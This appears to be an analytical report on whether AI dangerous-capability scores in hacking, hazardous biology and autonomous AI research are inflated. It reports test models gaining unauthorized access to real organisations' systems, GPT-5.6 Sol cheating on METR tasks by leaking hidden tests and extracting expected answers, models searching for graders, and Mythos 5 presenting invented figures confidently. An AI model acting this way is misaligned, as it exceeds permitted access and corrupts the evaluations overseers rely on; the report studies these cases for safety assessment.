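The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the right vulnerability, and suspects the problem is more widespread. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% may therefore be close to the maximum. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow a full exploit in the default setting. If that applies to the version OpenAI used, GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% means it exploited around three fifths of the vulnerabilities it could have. These problems with the benchmarks make the scores too low, as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench do.

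Budgets can matter more than any of this. Milner and colleagues limited each attempt to $3, and their models typically recovered the flag in 36% of runs on Cybench, a benchmark where Mythos Preview had scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview is a stronger model, but a few dollars is also very little to spend on a hard problem. With a budget that small, a score can understate what a model can do even if some of the answers leaked.

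### Known flaws and undefended networks

Hacking tests also have weaknesses unrelated to training. ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect an attacker could use to run code, so the model doesn't have to search for a usable one. It does leave the standard protections on, whereas ExploitGym turns them off by default.

Simulated networks are also easier than many real ones because they have weaker defences. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. No model has yet completed "Doing Life", the institute's range with basic defences.

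*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites two studies that suggest how much such details matter. In one, researchers added firewalls and extra machines to a set of known flaws, and every agent failed every task that required getting past a firewall. In the other, agents averaged 0.41 on the separate stages of an attack but completed fewer than 6% of whole attacks without human help. The second result is out of date as a measure of ability, because the strongest models now do far better on undefended networks, but it still shows that agents can score respectably on the stages of an attack while almost never completing a whole one.

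In all these cases the test is easier than attacking real systems, which is not the same as test inflation. To close the gap, testers would have to build harder targets or look at what models do to real software.

### Flaws found in real software

Finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software is a good test of whether a model's cyber skills extend beyond benchmarks, because the model can't have memorised the answers. The findings need to be confirmed by someone other than the model's developer.

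Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. That figure is the participants' own. The open-source part of the project is easier to check, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Findings | Who had checked them |
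|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Mostly nobody outside Anthropic |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Outside firms for 1,862; no such check for 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 | The software's maintainers |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidate bugs they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the remaining candidates, since the firms review the ones that seem most serious first. The rate also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers see no reason to fix.

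*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl's long history of audits makes it an unusually hard case, and VulnCheck says those reports came from a scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck also counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. It is unclear why the two differ.

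Claude also overrates the severity of what it finds. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Counts of "high or critical" vulnerabilities that rely on the model's own ratings may be nearly twice as high as they should be.

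Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it suspicious that so few of the flaws have patches and that Anthropic withholds the details. The secrecy makes the claims hard to check, though publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. The low number of patches is weaker evidence against the model, because volunteers maintain much of this software and some asked Anthropic to slow down so they could keep up. Even 217 fixes would show that the model finds flaws that experienced programmers had missed and thought worth fixing once they were reported.

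OpenAI's figures are larger and harder to interpret. It reports that people marked 70,000 findings from Codex Security as fixed, and that software judged more than 500,000 others to be fixed. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how many of these an attacker could have exploited. A smaller, five-day project with open-source maintainers gives firmer evidence. Security researchers using OpenAI's models raised hundreds of issues, and the open-source projects accepted dozens of patches.

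### More flaws or more searching?

Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations recorded each month. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Spending rose at the same time, so the increase may not be due entirely to a much better model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI's programme added more. If a model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 of computing, tripling the spending will uncover roughly three times as many flaws, at least until the easy ones run out.

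Models before Mythos Preview could also find vulnerabilities in real software. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Mozilla later fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. We don't know how much searching went into each number, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the model. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws, and that its advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms.

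Spending complicates comparisons between models, but it matters much less when judging whether the scores are inflated. A model that could only pass tests would not find hundreds of new flaws in Firefox, however much Mozilla spent running it.

The best evidence about exploits outside a benchmark comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI ran an unreleased "cyber-focused" model on the kernel in October, reported 2,300 possible bugs, and reproduced 1,700 of them. The model turned 948 of these into working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop system. The run cost about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per exploit.

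These are OpenAI's own figures, and the kernel's developers haven't yet reviewed most of the reports. But if even a tenth of the exploits are valid, the model can do on current software what ExploitBench and ExploitGym test on old flaws. The attacker in this scenario already has an account on the machine, and nobody is watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could break into a company from outside.

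### When models under test reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organisations' real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

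Very few of the 141,006 runs involved an attempt on a real system, so six in 141,006 is not a success rate. The incidents also don't support the highest exploit scores. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques and did not find or exploit a complex vulnerability. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw, which is better evidence of advanced skill but only a single case.

The incidents are more informative about tests on simulated networks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion. A test without active defenders may be fairly realistic for targets like these, and a high score on it may roughly reflect a model's ability to attack them. Three cases are too few to show how many organisations are in the same position.

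### Which cyber scores have support outside the test

High scores for finding flaws have the most support, because outside security firms have confirmed thousands of the discoveries and maintainers have patched hundreds. These confirmations and patches don't show how far Mythos Preview and later models are ahead of earlier ones, or whether the models rate the severity of their own findings accurately.

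There is good evidence that exploit-writing scores hold up for real software that a model can study and attack without time pressure, though most of that evidence comes from AI developers. There is some evidence that scores on undefended networks hold up for organisations with weak security. Scores on old competition problems deserve the least trust. Remembered solutions or shortcuts may account for perhaps a fifth to a third of such a score, and newer models are close to solving all of the problems.

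No public evidence shows that models do as well against well-defended networks as their scores on easier ranges might suggest. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the scores are inflated. To test whether a model could break into a bank, an evaluator would need a range where defenders respond and noisy attacks fail.

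## Is hazardous biology skill a by-product of science training?

Software maintainers can check whether a flaw reported by a model is real, but nobody can safely check a model's skill at hazardous biology in the same way. Testers rely instead on written questions, computer tasks and a few trials in which people work with a model. The best models now outscore specialists on virology questions. But in the largest published laboratory trial, beginners with access to models completed the work no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

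### The biology that developers work on

Developers openly try to make their models useful to biologists. Anthropic reports Opus 5's scores on tests of data analysis, protein design and laboratory protocols, and says these abilities support basic research and drug development. Experts at the company wrote many of the tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-analysis puzzles that human experts had solved | 88.5% | 90.1% | 89.0% |
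| Data-analysis puzzles that human experts had not solved | 42.4% | 49.4% | 46.5% |
| Analysing gene activity in single cells | 58.2% | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | 40.0% | 47.7% | 45.8% |
| Designing new proteins | 32.0% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 59.6% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 62.3% | 78.4% | 68.1% |

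Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in extending protocols and designing proteins. These gains don't prove that Anthropic trained the model on similar tasks, and the company describes its training data only in broad terms. But Anthropic writes its own tests of these skills and compares its models on them, so it presumably wants the skills to improve.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more explicit about training. Reflection AI built Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download, mainly for coding, reasoning and long tasks with tools. The company selected scientific material for pretraining and included science tasks in reinforcement learning.

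Companies also offer biology skill to customers. Anthropic is opening Mythos 5's biology skills to vetted users who have beneficial projects.

No developer claims to train models for weapons work, and both Anthropic and Reflection AI train theirs to refuse it. Capability training therefore probably doesn't target weapons work itself, but the same can't be said of the biology that such work depends on.

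### Where medicine and weapons work overlap

A researcher developing a vaccine or a gene therapy has to grow cells without contaminating them, assemble DNA, measure the results and work out why an experiment failed. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need many of the same skills. A model that becomes better at helping the researcher therefore also becomes better at helping with part of the weapon project.

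Other parts of a harmful project, such as planning an attack or getting around controls on dangerous materials, have no counterpart in ordinary research. Science training gives a model less direct practice at these, though general planning skill may still help.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known test in this field, says that it covers virology methods with both beneficial and harmful uses. The test leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows that a model knows a lot about laboratory virology, but is much weaker evidence of whether the model could guide someone through a weapons project.

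### Models against experts

A typical question describes a problem in a virology laboratory and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it chooses every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so guessing is much less useful than on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

When the test came out in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on all 322 questions, some of which include images, and the model scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. In July 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 59% for Opus 5 and 56% for Mythos 5.

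SecureBio has written similar tests of other biological knowledge. The table compares GPT-5.5's results with those of the best of 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested in late 2026.

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.1% (21.1% on the revised text-only set) | 52.0% | 56.4% (revised text-only set) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
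| Molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Rare, advanced biology | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

The two virology scores are not directly comparable, since Reflection AI used only the 107 text questions from a revised version of the test. Small differences between models also mean little, because a different set of 107 questions could easily move a score by five points. The lead over the experts is much too large for the choice of questions to explain. All 13 open-weight models also beat the expert reference on the human pathogen test, so the lead isn't confined to the most restricted models.

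Models score more than twice as high as virologists, but the scoring rule exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Suppose every question had six statements and an expert judged each one correctly 78% of the time. If the errors were independent, the expert would get all six right on about 22% of the questions. A model would need to judge each statement correctly about 90% of the time to score 52%. This is a clear advantage, but the gap between 78% and 90% is much smaller than the gap between 22% and 52%.

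The experts also lose points for disagreeing with other experts. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying it. A model that has read most of the published literature may be unusually good at predicting what specialists will agree on. That is useful in a laboratory adviser, but a virologist who departs from the consensus isn't necessarily giving bad advice.

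### Did science training produce this knowledge?

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the virology results should not be surprising, because models have improved at every science they have been tested on. On this view, a developer would have to make a special effort to produce a model that was excellent at biology but poor at virology.

The timing of the early results supports this view. SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. Reasoning models appeared later that year, so the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily can't have been necessary for this result. The model most likely learned the skill from textbooks, papers and discussions about experiments in its pretraining data. It also came out more than a year before the test did, so its developers could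 not have optimized for the published test.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the text-only virology questions had more than quadrupled. Models grew and their training changed in many ways over those years, so the comparison doesn't show how much science training contributed.

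According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model, which was built for programming, scored about as well as human experts on SecureBio's molecular biology test, but no better than similarly capable open models and in some cases worse. Its focus on code evidently didn't stop it from learning biology, but there is no sign that the coding practice gave it an advantage. Hacking is different, since coding exercises directly train many of the skills it requires.

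Hazardous biological knowledge seems to be a by-product, though mostly of learning biology from a very broad collection of text. A developer may be able to reduce it by filtering that text, which is different from simply not training on weapons tasks.

### What written questions leave out

A model can choose the right statements about a failed experiment on a test and still be little help to someone running the experiment. The test question supplies the relevant facts, but a person in a laboratory has to notice them, describe the problem to the model, judge its reply and follow its advice by hand. Reflection AI says the virology test doesn't measure successful laboratory work or how much a model improves anyone else's performance.

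Tests that require a model to complete a task with software cover part of this gap. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models with PhD biologists who could also program. Models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had more mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity.

Knowing more doesn't always make a model better at these tasks. Beam came first of the 13 open-weight models on the human pathogen questions and tied for third on virology, but came eleventh on both software tasks that Reflection AI used. Each had only ten cases, so the software rankings are rough. Still, a model that knows the right answer can fail a task by using a tool badly or choosing a poor strategy.

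None of these tests involves an actual laboratory.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured what people with very little laboratory experience could do in a laboratory. They randomly gave 77 of the 153 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

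The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The organisers gave the participants goals but no instructions, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before the random assignment. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their developers' filters on hazardous requests were switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

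Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference of one person is easily explained by chance.

The models may have helped with some of the individual tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. Participants with models also completed the cell task about six days sooner on average.

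Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped most with getting started and making partial progress, and much less with finishing a task.

### What the trial can rule out

The trial can't rule out that models substantially increase the number of people who complete the core sequence. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

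Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduced chance of success and a large increase. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

This interval makes an effect much larger than 2.6-fold unlikely for a typical task, but only for beginners using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the result deserves somewhat less confidence than if they had planned it in advance. The ratio also can't be large when a task is easy. For example, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate only 1.8-fold.

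The trial is weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. It also didn't test whether anyone could set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could enable.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Most participants used models released before GPT-5, which became available only in the trial's last weeks. Opus 5 scores far higher than those models on virology questions, but the trial is a good reason not to assume that people using Opus 5 would improve by as much.

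### Other measurements of uplift

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with ordinary resources such as internet search. It looks much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds attempted longer programming tasks. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

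That interval begins almost exactly where the laboratory interval ends. The two ratios measure different things, and accuracy can rise more than fourfold only if people initially get most answers wrong. But it is still striking that models can make beginners much better at answering questions and perhaps only slightly better at laboratory work.

The beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but they did worse than the models alone. Some beginners must have asked the wrong question, misunderstood a reply or replaced a correct answer with their own.

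Trained people may gain more from a model in some circumstances. In a written planning exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos Preview, PhD biologists scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that would have made them fail.

In a trial with newer models, Reflection AI asked 20 people without scientific training to plan a hazardous laboratory project in five hours. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Both models had scored more than twice as high as experts on the virology questions.

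Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. Nearly all participants failed, which is some evidence for this, but the trial had no group that used only the internet, so it couldn't measure uplift. A test on which almost everyone scores zero is also poor at detecting small improvements. Beam refuses hazardous biology requests much more often than Kimi K3, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

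### Why Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above Opus 5

Anthropic faced a similar mismatch when it assessed Opus 5. The model did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and slightly better on several, but Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 more capable of dangerous biological research.

Opus 5's automated results were strong. It led on virology questions and reached the level that Anthropic considers notable on two long computer-based virology tasks. It also did well on two tests that used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In the first, a model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, but no explanation of what the scores mean, and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that will score highly. Dyno had given the same exercise to 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology.

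Opus 5's average result over eight attempts was above the 75th percentile of those people on both parts of the exercise. Its typical designs and predictions were slightly better than Mythos 5's. In the other Dyno test, models predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of this test.

The order changed when Anthropic gave the models more time on the RNA exercise and showed them eight graded attempts by Mythos Preview. Opus 5 then scored slightly below Mythos 5 on all but one measure. Those attempts may have suited Mythos 5 better because it is closely related to Mythos Preview. But this version also required a model to learn from earlier attempts, as a scientist would.

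Anthropic's other evidence came from a small experiment that tested whether models could run a whole research project. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to a particular muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Opus 5 tried twice. In one attempt, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours.

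Anthropic says Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. On other tasks, it spent hours fixing an elaborate checking system before it had any results to check. This habit does little harm on a short exercise with a clear answer, but it can ruin a long project where the model must decide what is worth doing next.

This doesn't show that Opus 5's test scores were inflated, because a 24-hour research project isn't comparable to a two-hour exercise or a set of questions. The scores could accurately measure Opus 5's skill at short, well-defined tasks. Anthropic declined to treat them as a measure of anything broader, which would have been a mistake.

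Training might still be responsible for the mismatch between Opus 5's results on short and open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours models that check their answers carefully, because a program grades those answers. If Opus 5 learned to verify everything for that reason, the same training raised its scores on short tasks and made it worse at open-ended ones. This is only a guess, because Anthropic doesn't say where the habit came from.

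The evidence for the ranking is thin. It includes one run with Mythos 5 and two with an early version of Opus 5, which Anthropic may have improved before release. Anthropic also ran no expert trials with Opus 5, on the grounds that the model didn't advance the frontier, though such trials would have been a good way to test that claim.

Because of this ranking, Opus 5 received the same biology protections as Opus 4.8, while Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has extra biology filters. When those filters block a request in Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model answers it instead. If the automated tests were a better guide than the protein project, this arrangement would provide less protection than Anthropic intended.

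### Inflated scores or missing practical skill?

There are two obvious explanations for why models do so well on questions but help so little in the laboratory. Developers may have inflated the scores by optimizing for tests like these, or the tests may never have measured the practical skills that laboratory work needs.

If inflation were the main cause, models should do noticeably worse on material they could not have seen, but there is little sign of this. Opus 5 did well on Dyno's unpublished data. When SecureBio's virologists gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a then-unpublished study. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median expert on a test of virology questions that was created after the model.

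Reflection AI looked for a more general kind of inflation, in which a model learns to work out what a grader rewards. It found that Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched their test environments for files that might contain graders or expected answers. Such a habit could carry over from coding exercises to biology tests. But the searches found nothing useful, and a third model, GLM-5.2, got a perfect score on the DNA design task while hardly mentioning the grader. On the other software task, Beam often lost points by wrongly assuming that the grader would check only part of its solution.

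The case that models lack practical skill is stronger. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells without contaminating them may teach more than reading a correct description of it. Forty percent of the participants given models never uploaded an image, so the models often couldn't see what had gone wrong.

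Manual skill doesn't fully explain the results. Participants did better with models at growing cells, which depends heavily on technique, than at assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These mistakes were in text, so a written test could in principle have caught them.

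The organisers had chosen the models partly for their high scores on a benchmark of DNA assembly problems. Either that benchmark overstated what the models could do, or the participants failed to get the best work out of the models. The participants may have described their problems badly, and few would have recognised a wrong sequence. Participants who used the models more were also not measurably more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more conversation was not enough to get better help.

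Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the same models the trial's DNA task directly, with expert prompts and suitable software. If the models produced correct plans, the beginners' difficulty in using the models would be to blame. If the models still made the same errors, the benchmark must have overstated their skill, either because its scores were inflated or because its problems were easier than the trial's.

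Scores on virology questions seem to roughly reflect what models know, but to be a poor guide to what a beginner can do with that knowledge. On present evidence, optimization explains only a small part of this gap. The gap could shrink quickly if people became better at using models, or if developers made models that could watch an experiment and point out mistakes as they happened.

### Why developers act before they are sure

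Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model meets the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It meets the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

Anthropic says it can't be fully confident whether Opus 5 meets the lower threshold, but treats the model as though it does, as it already did with weaker models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also cites evidence that the model gives specific, usable information that could save even specialists a lot of time. The policy makes sense if a mistaken release could be catastrophic and unnecessary protections are merely inconvenient. It also means the classification doesn't show that the model has given anyone this kind of help.

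The higher threshold was harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of it because the model is weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious errors. But Anthropic also thinks the model could probably speed up an expert team and may already replace top specialists in a few areas, so it added the extra biology filters to Fable 5 without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

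Anthropic's testers also reported that in chemistry exercises, Mythos 5 gave figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. This limits the model's usefulness to beginners in particular, because the only way to tell was to work out the figures independently, which usually takes an expert.

Reflection AI reached a very different classification from similar test results. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", even though the model beats the expert reference on all four knowledge tests. The rating measures how much Beam adds to the danger from open-weight models people can already download, several of which score just as well. Beam could therefore keep the same rating if every open-weight model, including Beam, became much better at virology.

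## Are autonomy and AI research skills targets in their own right?

OpenAI says it wants a model that is good at AI research, whereas no AI developer says it wants one that is good at making biological weapons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI's safety framework also sets a danger threshold for AI self-improvement, so the company is trying to build an ability that it also tests for as a hazard.

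"Autonomy" covers several abilities, and developers treat them differently:

| Ability | What developers do about it |
|---|---|
| Working on long tasks without help | Build it into coding agents and sell it |
| Doing AI research | Use it daily; OpenAI names it as a goal |
| Copying itself to other machines | Test for it, but don't say they train for it |
| Acquiring money and computing power | Test for it, but don't say they train for it |

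The premise that nobody trains models for dangerous abilities is weakest for completing long tasks and doing AI research. It may still hold for self-replication and acquiring resources.

### What developers are working toward

A coding agent that needs help every few minutes saves its user little time, so developers have a strong commercial reason to build agents that can work alone for longer. Their own researchers are also heavy users. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

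OpenAI has stated its goal but doesn't describe the training tasks behind these agents. But parts of AI research suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards very well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many existing tests graded by a program. In one, an agent has a fixed time to improve a small language model's score on a set of questions. In another, it has to make a small model train faster. A developer could use tasks like these for training as easily as for testing.

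Other parts of research, such as choosing a question or recognising that an approach has failed, are harder to turn into exercises. Agents also get less practice at them in daily use. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and high-level planning still made up a minimal share in August. Capability training therefore probably targets the engineering side of AI research much more than the judgment it requires.

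### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. METR collects software tasks and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people who do them.
2. A model attempts the tasks without human help, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
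3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and *b* is 1. It should then succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

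An eight-hour horizon refers to eight hours of human working time, and the model may finish much sooner, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

The measure also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a relationship that could curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters less for the newest models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

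METR has used the time horizon to judge danger as well as progress. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend. METR cited this result when it concluded that the model posed little added risk of automating AI research or of "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control.

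The dangerous-capability test for autonomy and AI research is itself a set of software tasks, so any trick that works on automatically graded coding exercises could work on it directly, whereas it was unclear whether inflated coding scores carry over to the hacking and biology tests.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

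| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day, so a horizon of 270 hours comes from extending the curve far beyond anything METR tested. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longer tasks, which helps explain why the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

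An invented example shows why each rule can mislead. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five, two of which it could have solved honestly. Its real ability is 50%, but its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the cheated tasks are excluded.

Counting cheating as success inflates the score, but counting it as failure can make the score too low, as poor elicitation does, because a better prompt might have persuaded the model to do the work honestly. METR usually counts cheating as failure, so its score is probably a little too low when it catches every case, but any cheating it misses pushes the score up. METR thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not much better than other leading models at software and research tasks, though for this judgment it had to rely partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's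 developer.

Training is a likely source of the cheating. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever passes the check, including a trick that exposes the hidden tests. However, METR doesn't trace the cheating to GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and it believes prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

This case is a problem for the asymmetry argument because the test measures an ability that developers call dangerous, and its result can be far too high. The direction of the error depends on how carefully evaluators read the model's work and how they treat any cheating they find. The cheating may also involve real skill. A model that can smuggle an exploit into a submission has shown some hacking ability, even if it hasn't shown that it can finish a long software project.

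### Research that a program can't grade

Even when a model succeeds on METR's tasks without cheating, this shows only that it can do work with a checkable result. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research that has no such result. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that works on tables of data could detect a change in the kind of data.

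An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they then graded each of the agent's papers as they would a conference submission. This design prevented the agent from looking up the answers.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

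The research went badly. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to those of the original authors, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could help, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

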